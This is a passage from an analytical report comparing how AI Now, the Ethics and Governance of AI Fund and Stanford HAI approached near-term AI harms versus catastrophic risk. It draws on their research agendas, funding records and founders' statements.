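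The founders named four areas of research in the talk, and NYU Tandon listed much the same four at the launch that November.

*Bias and inclusion* covered prejudice in data and the narrow range of people who build AI. Crawford and Whittaker doubted that engineers could simply remove bias from a model, because the data come from human culture. One of their examples was a paper that claimed 90% accuracy in identifying convicted criminals from photographs of their faces.

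*Labour and automation* covered job losses, but the founders were at least as interested in software that hires, monitors and manages workers, such as the software Uber used to nudge its drivers into working longer hours.

*Rights and liberties* covered policing, immigration and the courts. The American Civil Liberties Union was AI Now's first partner, and the head of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law organisation, sat on its advisory board. Whittaker and colleagues later described an extreme example in which the American immigration authorities had altered their risk assessment software so that it recommended detention for every immigrant in custody.

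The fourth area, *safety and critical infrastructure*, seems the most likely to include catastrophe, but Crawford and Whittaker didn't explain the phrase in their talk. In earlier writing, Crawford and Calo had warned against using unreliable prototypes in "infrastructure such as hospitals or courtrooms", so Crawford evidently counted public institutions as infrastructure, as well as power stations and water pipes.

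In the same talk, the founders discussed automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's decision even after it has proved wrong. They noted that researchers had seen this in intensive care units and nuclear power plants. The reference to nuclear plants was the nearest they came to discussing a large-scale disaster, and it led into a question about software in the justice system. In 2018 Whittaker and colleagues drew attention to deaths caused by autonomous cars and to "unsafe and incorrect" cancer treatment recommendations from IBM's Watson system. AI Now seems to have understood safety as preventing injuries when machines that people rely on fail.

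The area also received the least work. The *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017), released in October 2017, a month before the launch, gave a chapter to each of the other three areas but replaced safety with "ethics and governance". None of the four recent publications that AI Now highlighted in 2018 was mainly about safety. One of them, *Anatomy of an AI System*, mapped the labour, data and natural resources behind Amazon's Echo speaker, which is infrastructure in a different sense.

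### Superintelligence in the annual reports

The 2017 and 2018 reports each opened with ten recommendations and a long summary. Superintelligence, general AI and human extinction do not appear in either report's recommendations or summary. The first recommendation in 2017 was that courts, hospitals, welfare offices and schools should stop using "black box" systems, which outsiders cannot inspect. Campolo and colleagues, who included both founders, also wrote that they were mostly concerned with the wider ethics of AI, which they distinguished from machine ethics.

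They had at least come across the literature on AI risk, because they cited some of it in their notes. They cited the collection *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* to support the remark that people disagree about what the risks are. For a remark about unethical research that serves "the interests of a few over the many", they cited a paper on how someone might create a malevolent AI. In both cases they used work on long-term risk to support a point about holding power to account.

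AI Now was also fairly friendly towards the Future of Life Institute, and counted its AI principles among several "positive steps". But AI Now objected that such codes depended on companies adopting them voluntarily. This objection was about enforcement, and someone who feared superintelligence could easily share it.

The 2018 report implies a sharper disagreement. Whittaker and colleagues argued that a national AI safety body would struggle because nobody could have enough expertise in health, education, welfare and criminal justice at once. They wanted existing regulators to oversee AI in their own fields, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. A year earlier the founders had mentioned, apparently with approval, a proposal for a National Algorithm Safety Board, so they may have changed their minds.

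Their argument is strong for hospital software, because a medical regulator is far more likely to know why asthmatic patients are missing from the records. It is weaker for a general-purpose model that millions of people use for unrelated tasks. If such a model had a dangerous flaw, each regulator could reasonably think it was another regulator's job to find it.

By 2019 the institute had turned towards political organising. *AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe et al., 2019) described tenants who opposed facial recognition in their housing and students who protested against technology companies' contracts with military and border agencies. According to Digital Watch's *AI Now Institute publishes 2019 report*, it found that such groups, along with workers, journalists and researchers, had done more than corporate ethics statements to press companies and governments to set limits. Such movements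 need members with a grievance, so they are poorly suited to addressing harms that nobody has yet suffered.

### Donors and the rule against corporate money

AI Now's early donors suited this agenda. Ford gave its grant for civil rights work, and the Fund was another early backer. The institute also had close ties to industry, since Crawford kept her post at Microsoft and Whittaker hers at Google. Even so, in 2018 the founders listed Google's work on a military drone programme among the year's scandals, while Whittaker still worked there.

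The AI Now Institute's present ban on corporate money is stricter. The institute says it refuses this money because it studies technology companies. Its income comes from foundations, which generally fund its research as a whole rather than particular projects. A foundation could therefore ask for a study of superintelligence but would have trouble requiring one.

### Large-scale harm by another route

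Campolo and colleagues discussed harm to whole societies in their chapter on rights. Writing in the first year of Donald Trump's presidency, they asked how populist and authoritarian governments might use AI and how AI might "centralize authority and power".

Their main historical example was the Book of Life, a population register in apartheid South Africa. Between 1967 and 1983, IBM helped the government classify people by race, and officials used the results to move those they called non-white out of their homes and into segregated areas. The system was full of technical faults and the government eventually abandoned it, but it had still served its political purpose by fixing a racial identity to each person.

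The register supports Cave's point that a disaster doesn't require a machine with a will of its own. In South Africa, a system that worked badly was enough to cause one, because a government with power over millions of people wanted to use it. A system that worked better would presumably have made things worse, so people who worry about future AI also have reason to study the register.

Campolo and colleagues also warned that the gap in power between those who collect data and those who supply it was nearing a level that might make it "very hard to reverse". Catastrophes differ from ordinary political failures, which a country can correct at the next election, largely because they are hard to reverse. The researchers also gave lethal autonomous weapons "special urgency" and reported autonomous weapons scholar Heather Roff's argument that commanders might not know how weapons that learn would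 behave in battle.

None of this amounts to a research programme on catastrophe. The reports did not rank harms by scale. A report that did so would have given a chapter to the accusations that Facebook had incited ethnic cleansing in Myanmar. AI Now Report 2018 puts them in a list of the company's troubles, between lawsuits over discrimination and possible breaches of housing law.

Concentrated power has since become central to the institute's work. In late 2025 the AI Now Institute described its purpose as turning AI away from unchecked commercial surveillance, the "consolidation of power in very few companies" and a lack of public accountability. That autumn one of its directors spoke about AI governance at the United Nations, and another staff member commented on the remedy in the US government's case against Google.

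Its staff has changed too. The 14 people on its list included an adviser on safety and security and a national security fellow. The institute also had a chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf. Whittaker was still chief adviser, but Crawford was no longer listed. Job titles can mislead, but these posts would have seemed unusual in 2017, when AI Now's main partner was a civil liberties group.

### Harm that has no victims yet

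A critic focused on long-term risk could object to AI Now's method while accepting everything Crawford wrote about courts and hospitals. The institute's researchers mostly find harms by studying people whom a system has already hurt. This works when the first failures are small enough to learn from, as with the pneumonia software, but if the first serious failure destroyed a society, the evidence would come too late.

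Crawford's point about exposure is also weaker at that scale, because the people she wanted to protect have at least as much at stake as Musk does. A machine that killed everyone would kill the poor too, and the poor usually suffer most in lesser disasters.

Crawford and Calo did not answer this objection directly, but their article provides much of a reply. They wanted researchers to examine a system from its conception and to ask whether anyone should build it at all. A regulator with the power to stop an unreliable diagnostic tool might also be able to stop a more dangerous system. A government that can't hold the maker of sentencing software to account is unlikely to control the maker of a superintelligence. On this reasoning, work on present harms would help build the institutions that long-term safety needs. The National Science and Technology Council took a similar view that same month.

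The reply is convincing about companies and governments, but less convincing about the machines themselves. Auditing loan software for bias teaches someone how to obtain records and compare groups of applicants, but very little about how to correct a system that resists correction. That was Bostrom's concern, and someone has to work on it separately. AI Now could fairly answer that it didn't have to, since institutes at Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley had already begun. Its narrow mandate in 2017 therefore did almost nothing to hold back the study of superintelligence.

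### The rating

AI Now belongs under *admitted in practice* for catastrophic risk, but only because the term covers harm to a whole society as well as extinction. The rating depends on what its researchers wrote about authoritarian government in 2017 and about surveillance as a means of "centralized control and oppression" in 2018. These subjects were a small share of the work, and the passages on populism and population registers fill about two of the 36 pages of the 2017 report. A strict reader could object that the researchers treated even these harms as violations of rights rather than catastrophes, which would lower the rating to *absent*.

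The rating for superintelligence alone would be *rejected in so many words*, based on Crawford's essay. But she wrote it a year before the institute existed and had softened her position within four months. The case for *admitted in practice* is stronger for 2025 than for the founding years, because by 2025 the institute's stated purpose included addressing the concentration of power.

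## The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund: grants for near-term public uses

The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, an early backer of AI Now, also concentrated on systems already in use. Crawford thought the money was going to the wrong risks, but the fund's founders worried that engineers and companies would decide what AI was for before anyone else had a say.

### A counterweight to industry

In the launch statement, which Omidyar Network published in January 2017, the donors wrote that algorithms were already changing which news stories people saw, which loans they could get and what work they did. They called this influence "pervasive but often concealed" and therefore wanted social scientists, philosophers, faith leaders, lawyers and others to help shape the technology.

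Hoffman pointed out that AI could influence decisions in schools, hospitals and courts even though the data and code behind those decisions were "largely invisible". Alberto Ibargüen, president of the Knight Foundation, which supports journalism and the arts, said that people pass their values on to the algorithms they create. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who co-founded the Berkman Klein Center, described the common thread as a "shift of reasoning and judgment away from people". He thought this could free people for deeper work but could also cut big decisions off from human understanding and accountability.

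At the launch, Zittrain came closest to raising long-term risk. He worried about a world in which people no longer understand or control the big decisions, which is roughly what Bostrom feared. But the donors' examples were loans, news and criminal justice, and the Fund went on to work in those areas.

The description of the Fund as a "counterweight" came later. Etulain and colleagues, who evaluated the Fund for the research firm Caribou Digital, found in interviews that its leaders had always meant it to offset the resources of industry. Zittrain told them that advances in AI would come from "whoever has the data or the most PhDs", and that big companies supported more doctoral researchers than universities did. The leaders were recalling their plans after five years and may have remembered them as clearer than they were. But the founders had written in 2017 that two universities could bring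 together voices that "industry-driven" efforts might not.

Access Now's experience with the Partnership on AI gave this argument some support. A group of large technology companies formed the Partnership in 2016, and it was supposed to give companies and outside groups equal representation. Access Now, a digital rights organisation that the Fund supported, joined it but left in 2020 because it had not found that the Partnership changed its member companies' attitudes.

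The smaller of the two difficulties with the counterweight argument is money. The evaluators conceded that donors could never match what industry and major governments spend on AI, and $23 million over five years is very little by comparison. Much of it also came from technology fortunes, such as Hoffman's and eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's. There is no sign that this made the grants less critical of the industry, and some paid for campaigns against products that technology companies sell.

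The larger problem is that the argument doesn't favour work on present harms over work on long-term risk. Companies have little commercial reason to study how their future products might escape control, so philanthropists could just as well offset industry by funding that research, as Musk and Open Philanthropy had already tried to do in 2015. The argument supports the Fund's actual scope only if one also believes that the money should go first to places where AI already affects the public.

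### "Near-term arenas"

The founders stated that belief most clearly on the website of the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, as they later called the Fund. They wrote that the Initiative was supporting work in three domains they believed to be "among the most impactful, near-term arenas" where people were deploying automation and machine learning.

*AI and justice* covered how courts and public agencies use automated systems. *Information quality* covered disinformation and how machine learning influences public debate. *Autonomy and interaction* covered people's moral intuitions about machines such as driverless cars, the subject of the Media Lab's Moral Machine experiment.

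Here "near-term" describes where AI was in use, and the claim is only that these uses were among the most important. The sentence also begins with "At present", which left the founders free to add a fourth domain. They were stating a priority without rejecting anything, and someone could have written the same phrase whether they thought superintelligence was fifty years away or impossible.

MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects*, from 2017, lists the fund's first three domains as media and information quality, social and criminal justice, and autonomous vehicles. Ibargüen called them "just a beginning", but the only real change was that autonomous vehicles later became part of a wider domain.

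The founders also revealed something about their horizons when they described their neighbours. In Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ*, they answered a question about how the Fund differed from other recent AI initiatives. They credited five with important contributions:

- the White House, which had held the 2016 workshops
- Data & Society, a research institute in New York
- the Partnership on AI
- AI100, a Stanford project to study AI's effects over a hundred years
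- AI Now

None of the five was mainly concerned with catastrophic risk, although AI100 took a long view. The founders left out the Leverhulme Centre, which had opened three months earlier, as well as CSER, the Future of Life Institute and Bostrom's institute at Oxford. The question was about initiatives from the past year, which might excuse some of these omissions, but the founders included AI100, which dates from 2014.

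The founders probably listed the people they knew and worked with, and AI Now was already planning its July 2017 symposium with them. The list shouldn't be read as hostile, since the Fund gave the Leverhulme Centre a grant the same year.

### Who chose the grants

Hoffman and Omidyar Network each committed $10 million, the Knight Foundation $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta $1 million each. The three largest donors formed a governing board with the two anchor institutions, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab. The Miami Foundation administered the fund.

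The FAQ names eight principals: Hoffman, Omidyar, Ibargüen and Zittrain; Urs Gasser, the Berkman Klein Center's executive director; Joi Ito and Tenzin Priyadarshi of the Media Lab; and Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Maryland. They knew a great deal about the internet, law and the media, but none specialized in the risks of advanced AI.

In October 2017 the Fund gained an 18-member steering committee with six voting members. It is unclear who the six were, but the three main donors and two anchors had made up the original board, so they probably held most of the votes. The committee hired Tim Hwang as director to coordinate the choice of projects with the anchors and oversee all grants.

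Etulain and colleagues reported that the Fund wanted to work with a "Silicon Valley mindset", without an overly formal process. It gave out money in three ways.

| Route | Awards | Sum | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual grants to the two anchors | 5 | $14,482,436 | 62.1% |
| Grants found through the networks of the director and the anchors | 29 | $8,093,448 | 34.7% |
| An open call in 2019 | 7 | $750,000 | 3.2% |

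The anchors therefore sat on the board, received more than three-fifths of the money and helped find the recipients of most of the rest. Besides the Berkman Klein Center, five other Harvard recipients shared about $1.3 million. This was a very closed arrangement for a fund whose founders had promised to include the broadest possible set of voices.

Martin Tisné, who worked for Luminate, the Omidyar organisation that took over the gift, told the evaluators that in 2016 the field was moving rapidly and "hadn't taken shape at all". An open call might have produced hundreds of applications in a subject with few recognised experts to judge them. Without one, Hwang and the anchors could support good projects they already knew about.

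But this way of choosing grants also helps explain how long-term risk could receive very little without anyone deciding against it. In 2017 the founders wrote that they were not planning an open call. When they did hold one, it was for projects on AI and the news, as the Berkman Klein Center's *Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative* describes. A researcher on long-term risk who didn't know Hwang or anyone at the anchor institutions had no obvious way to get funding. People at a centre that studies the internet and society are also much more likely to know someone who works on misinformation than someone who works on machines that resist correction.

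### Joi Ito and the singularity

Of the Fund's founders, Ito said the most publicly about general AI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. He directed the Media Lab until 2019, when he resigned amid criticism of the lab's funding. According to MIT News, he discussed AI with President Obama at the White House in October 2016, three months before the Fund's launch, for an issue of Wired that Obama guest-edited.

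Ito told Obama that the people at the core of AI research were mostly young white men who were happier talking to computers than to people. According to ETCentric's *President Obama and MIT Media Lab Director Talk Future of AI*, he said many of them felt that if they could build "that science-fiction, generalized AI", nobody would have to worry about messy things like politics and society. In the longer extract that Alberto (2016) circulated, Ito added that they expected machines to "just figure it all out for us".

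Ito's criticism resembles Crawford's remark, from the same year, about affluent white men and superintelligence, though she was criticising people who feared it. Ito objected to people who hoped for superintelligence and treated a future machine as a way to avoid political problems. Bostrom could have agreed, since he also thought a powerful machine would not sort out human values on its own.

After the launch, Ito (2017) broadened the criticism in *Resisting Reduction*. The paper argued that endless financial growth was not a good model for thinking about AI, and neither was the singularity, the idea that AI will improve itself faster and faster until it leaves humans far behind. Ito preferred the model of an ecosystem, in which many kinds of value respond to one another, so that the whole can flourish without any part growing without limit.

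In a 2019 Wired article, *Forget about artificial intelligence, extended intelligence is the future*, Ito called that essay a manifesto against the singularity movement. He described the singularity as "a religion", created mostly by people who had used computers to solve problems that once seemed impossibly complex. Computing had made them rich and powerful, and he thought they had come to see the whole world as something to compute.

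Ito's alternative was "extended intelligence", the study of humans and machines as one system instead of as rivals. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Forget about artificial intelligence, extended intelligence is the future* (2019), he wrote that designing systems to be "responsible, aware and robust elements" of larger ones mattered more than trying to control or even understand them.

The argument has some force against people who expect technology to solve politics, but much less against people who fear advanced AI. Calling their belief a religion describes the believers, who might still be right about the machines. Anyone who built a system far more capable than its makers would need to know how to make it responsible and robust. Ito's advice assumes that someone can solve this problem, known as value alignment.

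It is harder to judge how far his views shaped the Fund. His main concern at the launch was that machines might repeat and amplify human biases, which fits the grants well. But apart from the Obama interview, he published these attacks after the Fund had chosen its first areas, and the other founders had their own reasons for choosing those areas. His opinions also did not stop the Fund from later paying a group at Bostrom's institute to ask researchers about human-level AI and extinction.

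### Where the money went

Readers can use the evaluators' list of grants to compare the fund's spending with its stated priorities. The recipients below are the two anchor institutions, the four largest others whose grant amounts are clear, and a few relevant to catastrophic risk.

| Recipient | Sum | Share of total | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkman Klein Center | $8,314,773 | 35.6% | AI principles, human rights, training for public officials |
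| MIT Media Lab | $6,167,663 | 26.4% | Social media, criminal justice, driverless cars |
| The Markup | $750,000 | 3.2% | Start-up money for a newsroom that investigates technology |
| Harvard's Shorenstein Center | $700,000 | 3.0% | Media manipulation |
| AI Now | $662,000 | 2.8% | Bias, data collection, healthcare |
| ACLU of Massachusetts | $500,000 | 2.1% | A campaign against face surveillance |
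| Harvard's programme on the law of armed conflict | $280,685 | 1.2% | AI in war |
| Leverhulme Centre | $252,291 | 1.1% | Interpretable machine learning |
| Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | $250,000 | 1.1% | Surveys of experts and the public |

By a rough classification, at least $3.3 million of the $8.8 million granted outside the anchor institutions went to journalism, misinformation and social media. Courts, policing and surveillance came next among the Fund's chosen areas, with a little over $1 million. These grants are consistent with the Fund's website, so the founders seem to have meant what they wrote about near-term uses.

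The AI Now grant funded research on how institutions were building AI into "existing critical infrastructures", including healthcare. One result was a method for assessing an algorithm's effects before a public agency uses it. AI Now reported that the Canadian government then proposed to require such assessments for its own automated systems.

The Leverhulme Centre's grant, for interpretability under European data protection law, is best counted as near-term. The centre held workshops for lawyers and computer scientists, and its researchers, including co-founder Zoubin Ghahramani, published technical papers on interpretable models and on fairness. Interpretability might one day help someone catch a dangerous model, but none of this work depended on systems much more capable than those of 2017. Counting the grant as long-term purely because of the recipient's name would double the long-term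 share, to about 2.2%.

Two other kinds of grant could relate to harm to a whole society. One funded the Harvard programme on war. According to Dustin Lewis, who worked on the programme, its research and briefings influenced the International Committee of the Red Cross's call for a ban on some autonomous weapons. Most of its publications, however, were about whether armed forces could use AI lawfully, and Lewis argued in one essay that detention, humanitarian services, naval systems and legal advice deserved more attention. These subjects do not include war on a scale that could destroy a country.

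The other is the work on misinformation. Cave counts the collapse of democracy among the disasters that technology can cause, so on his view the Fund spent millions on work on an early stage of such a disaster. That seems too generous, because the researchers were not studying how a democracy collapses. A typical project tested whether reminding people to think about accuracy made them share fewer false stories, which may well have done democracy some good.

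### The grant to GovAI

GovAI, then part of Bostrom's institute, is the one clear exception to the Fund's focus on near-term uses. It studied how governments and companies might manage much more powerful AI. The Fund helped pay for GovAI's 2018 survey of the American public and for a survey of AI researchers in autumn 2019.

For the second survey, GovAI and its partners wrote to 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 answered at least part of it. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reported the part on governance. In that part, each researcher rated the importance of five issues drawn at random from a list of 13, which ranged from bias in hiring to the failure of critical AI systems and value alignment. Other questions covered how much priority AI safety should have, whether laboratories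 should review risky research before publishing it, and what the researchers would do if their employer began to work on autonomous weapons.

The portion on forecasting came closer to long-term risk than anything else in the evaluators' account of the Fund's projects. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) asked researchers much the same question about the arrival of human-level AI as the 2018 survey had asked the public. Respondents then divided their probability between five possible long-run effects on humanity. The median respondent gave 2% to the worst, "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

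Even so, the grant's 1.1% share of the spending probably overstates the Fund's work on catastrophe. Many of the survey questions were about privacy, surveillance and bias, topics the Fund supported elsewhere. The same survey was also used for a study of where AI researchers would like to live and work, which is on the evaluators' list of publications.

Besides the Fund, both papers credit a US defence research programme and Open Philanthropy, which supported them through a grant to Oxford for research on the global politics of AI. The forecasting paper also credits the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker focused on the long-term future. With such donors available, GovAI might well have asked about extinction without funding from Hoffman or Omidyar.

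The evaluators did not describe the anchor institutions spending any of their $14.5 million on long-term risk. They listed projects on facial recognition, a tool that lets people adjust their own social media feeds, and a study of whether women and men describe chest pain differently. They may have omitted a seminar on superintelligence, but they would surely have mentioned a substantial programme.

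### What the evaluators found

The Miami Foundation hired Caribou Digital in August 2021, as the money was running out. Etulain and colleagues reviewed more than 200 documents and conducted 30 interviews. They also sent a survey to 37 of the 39 grantees, but only eight replied.

The evidence is clearly biased, because most of it comes from people who had received the money. Of the 30 interviews, 25 were with grantees, three with the anchors and only two with outside organisations. The Fund had never set out how its grants were supposed to change anything, so the evaluators had to reconstruct a theory afterwards and judge the results against it. Their spending figures are much more reliable than those for influence.

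The grantees reported producing more than 250 publications and about 20 software tools. In a random sample of 45 academic papers, a third had at least 100 citations, but nearly a third had five or fewer. About one grantee in three gave examples of informing officials or companies, and one in four linked its work to a specific change in policy or practice. Seven grantees, which together received almost $1.4 million, reported no effect beyond the work itself.

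The best results were local and concrete. The ACLU of Massachusetts used part of its $500,000 grant to hire a policy lawyer and helped win bans on face surveillance in several of the state's cities and towns. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported defendants seeking to challenge DNA analysis software, and a court ordered the maker to show its code to the defence. Amazon used research from the Oxford Internet Institute to add a bias test to one of its products.

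These results are a good argument for working on near-term uses. A town council can publicly ban a camera system within a year or two. Work to prevent a catastrophe produces no such visible result, so donors who want evidence of success will tend to prefer work on present harms, whatever they think about the size of the risks. But the evaluators had no comparable group of long-term grants, so they couldn't judge whether the Fund was right to prefer near-term work.

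Etulain and colleagues did find gaps. Four-fifths of the money went to universities, and only six grantees were based outside the United States. The anchors never made an official effort to bring the grantees together, and one respondent called the wider field "a morass". The evaluators recommended that future donors choose more varied recipients, define the community they want to build and plan from the start how to measure results. They did not list the near-absence of work on more powerful systems as a gap, and by early 2022 neither they nor the Fund's leaders seem to have regarded it as a failure.

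### The rating

The Fund's rating for catastrophic risk is *admitted in practice*, based on the GovAI grant and about 1.1% of the spending. For 2017 alone the rating would be *absent*, because GovAI was not among the nine organisations funded that year and the founding papers do not mention catastrophic risk.

*Rejected in so many words* would be too strong even for Ito. He attacked a belief about where AI was heading, but he spoke for himself and did not say that the Fund should refuse to study extinction. A better objection to the Fund's rating is that it is too generous, since GovAI asked researchers how likely a catastrophe was and the Fund paid nobody to work out how to prevent one. But finding out what experts expect is a normal first step in studying any risk, and the Fund helped pay for the survey that included the extinction question.

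## Stanford HAI: steering AI research towards human benefit

Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, who founded HAI, wanted to change how people build AI, whereas the Fund mostly paid people to examine software that companies had already built. They thought AI would serve humanity better if philosophers, historians, doctors and lawyers worked on it alongside engineers, so they planned an institute that would develop AI as well as study its effects.

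### The founders' plan

Li and Etchemendy's *Opening the Gate* (Stanford HAI, 2019) describes a conversation they had in the summer of 2016, when Etchemendy was Stanford's provost, its chief academic officer. Li told him that the people building the future nearly all came from mathematics, computer science and engineering, and that very few were women or members of under-represented groups. Etchemendy had helped humanities scholars use technology as provost, and Li wanted to "bring the humanities and social thinking into tech".

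Crawford and Ito complained about the same narrow group that year. Crawford set out to examine the group's products from outside, while Li sought to widen the group.

Li then took a sabbatical at Google as chief scientist of AI for its cloud business. The scale of the industry's investment made her more committed to the plan. In March 2018 she wrote a New York Times essay that introduced the phrase "human-centered AI", according to Synced's *Stanford University Launches Human-Centered AI Institute* (2019). She wrote that AI "is made by humans, intended to behave like humans". HAI's case rests largely on this idea, because if AI takes its character from its makers, a better mix of makers should produce better AI.

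The founders announced the initiative in October 2018 and launched the institute on 18 March 2019, with about 200 faculty members and a speech by Bill Gates. They gave it three principles, which were also its research areas. About 50 projects were already under way, and most of the examples the founders gave fit one principle fairly clearly.

| Principle | Aim | Examples of early projects |
|---|---|---|
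| Human impact | To study and forecast AI's effects on people, and guide its development accordingly | Regulation, the future of work, trust, bias |
| Augmentation | To build tools that help people instead of replacing them | Intensive care, personalised learning, placing refugees |
| Intelligence | To make AI as subtle and nuanced as human intelligence | Links with neuroscience, learning from less data |

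### Risk and control in the founding texts

In its 2018 announcement, Stanford HAI promised "risk and reward in equal measure" and named insecure jobs, convincing fakes and biased software as the risks. In 2019 Li and Etchemendy added breaches of privacy and products that companies had released without proper safety tests. Stanford's president, Marc Tessier-Lavigne, gave a similar list at the launch. These were all present harms, and nobody mentioned extinction.

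The founders did write about control, by which they meant society's ability to control the spread of a technology. They contrasted AI with nuclear energy and biotechnology, because people all over the world could work on AI and it was fairly easy to start. "We can't control something so diffuse," they wrote, though they thought people could do much to guide it. Bostrom was worried about a different problem, whether anyone could correct or switch off a machine.

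Guidance of this kind can reduce harm from many careless developers, since each one who learns better does less damage. It would do much less to prevent a catastrophe that a single laboratory or army could cause by ignoring the advice. The premise is also less plausible now. James Landay, a computer scientist who co-founded HAI and now directs it, spoke in 2026 of "the frontier AI companies dominating artificial intelligence today" (quoted in Stanford HAI, *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute*, 2026). A government has a better chance of controlling a few large companies than a technology that anyone can develop.

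The intelligence principle is the most awkward of the three for anyone who shares Bostrom's fears, because it committed HAI to making machines more capable. Etchemendy called it a bet that the future of AI would draw on our understanding of human intelligence. Alison Gopnik, a Berkeley psychologist, explained at the launch that children can generalise from a few examples and gather their own evidence. She thought that studying how they do this could make machines more intelligent. The founders did not say what should happen if machines became more intelligent than humans.

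Rob Reich, a political scientist and one of HAI's first associate directors, came closest to raising the question of long-term risk. According to Stanford HAI's *Stanford's New Institute Will Unite Humanities and Computer Science* (2019), which confused him with the former labour secretary of the same name, he said that "the quest for artificial general intelligence" raised profound ethical, political and social questions. He was trying to bring engineers and social scientists together in research and teaching, so he evidently expected such questions to come up in HAI's ordinary work. But his remark fell far short of a research programme on catastrophe.

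### Where safety sat

In the university's launch announcement, Adams listed the Center for AI Safety among HAI's partners. This was a group of Stanford researchers, mostly engineers, that started in 2018. It is unrelated to the San Francisco non-profit of the same name, which published a one-sentence warning about extinction in 2023.

An early prospectus from the Stanford Center for AI Safety names four professors who worked on proofs that hardware and software behave correctly, decisions under uncertainty, and robots that interact safely with people. The aim was to give people grounds for confidence in AI systems and so help society adopt them.

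Steve Eglash, HAI's director of research, described some of this work in *Progress Toward Safe and Reliable AI* (Stanford HAI, 2019). His best example is Reluplex, a program that checks a neural network against a rule for every input in a given range, instead of testing a sample. The researchers tried it on an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for drones. One rule was that if another drone approached from the left, the system should advise a strong turn to the right. They proved in an hour and a half that the network always did so. For a more complicated rule, Reluplex took 11 hours to find a case in which the network gave the wrong advice, and the researchers corrected the error in a different network.

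This is a much stronger guarantee than a test flight could give, but it depends on an exact description of what the system should do. An engineer can write "turn right" as a formula, but nobody knows how to do that for "do what people want", which is the hard part of value alignment. The method could one day help with more powerful systems, but in 2019 the researchers were using it to prevent plane crashes. The worst failures Eglash mentioned were deaths, losses of hundreds of millions of dollars and mistakes in controlling power stations and chemical plants.

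Stanford started a programme on human extinction outside HAI. Stephen Luby, an epidemiologist, and Paul Edwards, who had studied climate change and the role of computers in nuclear war, first taught a course called "Preventing Human Extinction" in spring 2019, around the time HAI launched. Its four subjects were uncontrollable AI, nuclear war, climate change and plague. The course drew more students than Luby and Edwards expected. Open Philanthropy and local effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, then approached Luby, which led to the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative (SERI), according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020).

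SERI was based at the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies, not at HAI. Neither its founders nor HAI's seem to have explained why. The most likely reason is that both teachers were already fellows of the Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), which is part of the Freeman Spogli Institute, as Open Philanthropy noted when it recommended a first grant of $250,000. Three of their four subjects also had little to do with AI, and student applicants for SERI's first summer projects were most interested in climate change.

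So SERI's location outside HAI is poor evidence that HAI rejected work on existential risk. HAI was even setting up a fellowship in international security with CISAC at the time. Still, the arrangement gave Stanford students and donors who worried about extinction a separate group to join or fund, much as CSER did at Cambridge. Open Philanthropy recommended another $1.5 million for SERI in 2021, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* (2021), and later a further $630,000.

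### Donors and advisers

HAI's backers came mostly from the technology industry and the firms that invest in it. Hoffman, one of the Fund's main donors, chaired HAI's first advisory council. Its 17 members included Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company, Jeff Dean of Google, Kevin Scott and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and several venture capitalists. None came from a trade union or a civil rights organisation.

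The council soon became more varied. By 2020, Stanford HAI listed as members Mary Kay Henry, the leader of a large service workers' union; former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a California Supreme Court justice.

The donors' influence on the mandate is hard to measure. Stanford HAI's *Support HAI* says that individuals, foundations and companies were deeply engaged when the founders "conceived and launched" the institute. But it doesn't say what the donors asked for, and no published condition required HAI to study or avoid a particular risk. The founders' own account describes the plan as Li's idea, which professors and deans then developed.

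Donors can now steer HAI's research through gifts. They can fund one research project for $100,000 or a track of projects for $1 million. HAI gives education, health and sustainability as examples of tracks, which suggests that it expects donors to want these topics. A donor could presumably ask for a track on catastrophic risk.

### Foundation models and a wider idea of risk

HAI's scope widened most visibly in August 2021, when its new centre for research on foundation models published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021). The report introduced the term "foundation models" for models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. More than a hundred people wrote it, including Li, Etchemendy and Reich.

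The main argument about risk in "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" is that developers were building more and more products on the same few poorly understood models, which Bommasani and colleagues called "risky business". The models' abilities emerge from training, so their makers don't fully know what the models can do or how they will fail. GPT-3, for instance, could pick up a new task from a written prompt, although nobody had specifically trained it to do so. Every product built on such a model inherits its flaws.

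If AI were still the mix of technologies that Crawford and Whittaker described, a flaw in one hospital's software would stay in that hospital. But if hospitals, courts and banks all use versions of one model, they could all fail in the same way at once.

The technical part of the report also has a chapter on AI safety and alignment, alongside chapters on data, security and computing systems. The chapter considers catastrophes that future models might cause, including by pursuing a badly specified goal, as Bostrom had feared. Extinction had become a legitimate subject for an HAI publication, but it was still a minor one, since the chapter takes up only about four of some 160 pages.

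### Li on extinction and on California's laws

Li has mostly put other concerns ahead of long-term risk. According to Stanford HAI's *Initiative Overview*, she said after she and Reich met President Biden in June 2023 that they had told him this was "America's moonshot moment for AI". She spoke of curing cancer and of large investment, which she said "responsible stewardship" should balance. That November, she told the Guardian that present risks concerned her more than the extinction Hinton and others were warning about. Etchemendy seems to have said little in public about long-term risk.

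In 2024 Li opposed a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm, because she thought it would damage open-source and university research. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked her, Cuéllar and the Berkeley computer scientist Jennifer Chayes to lead a report on what the state should do instead.

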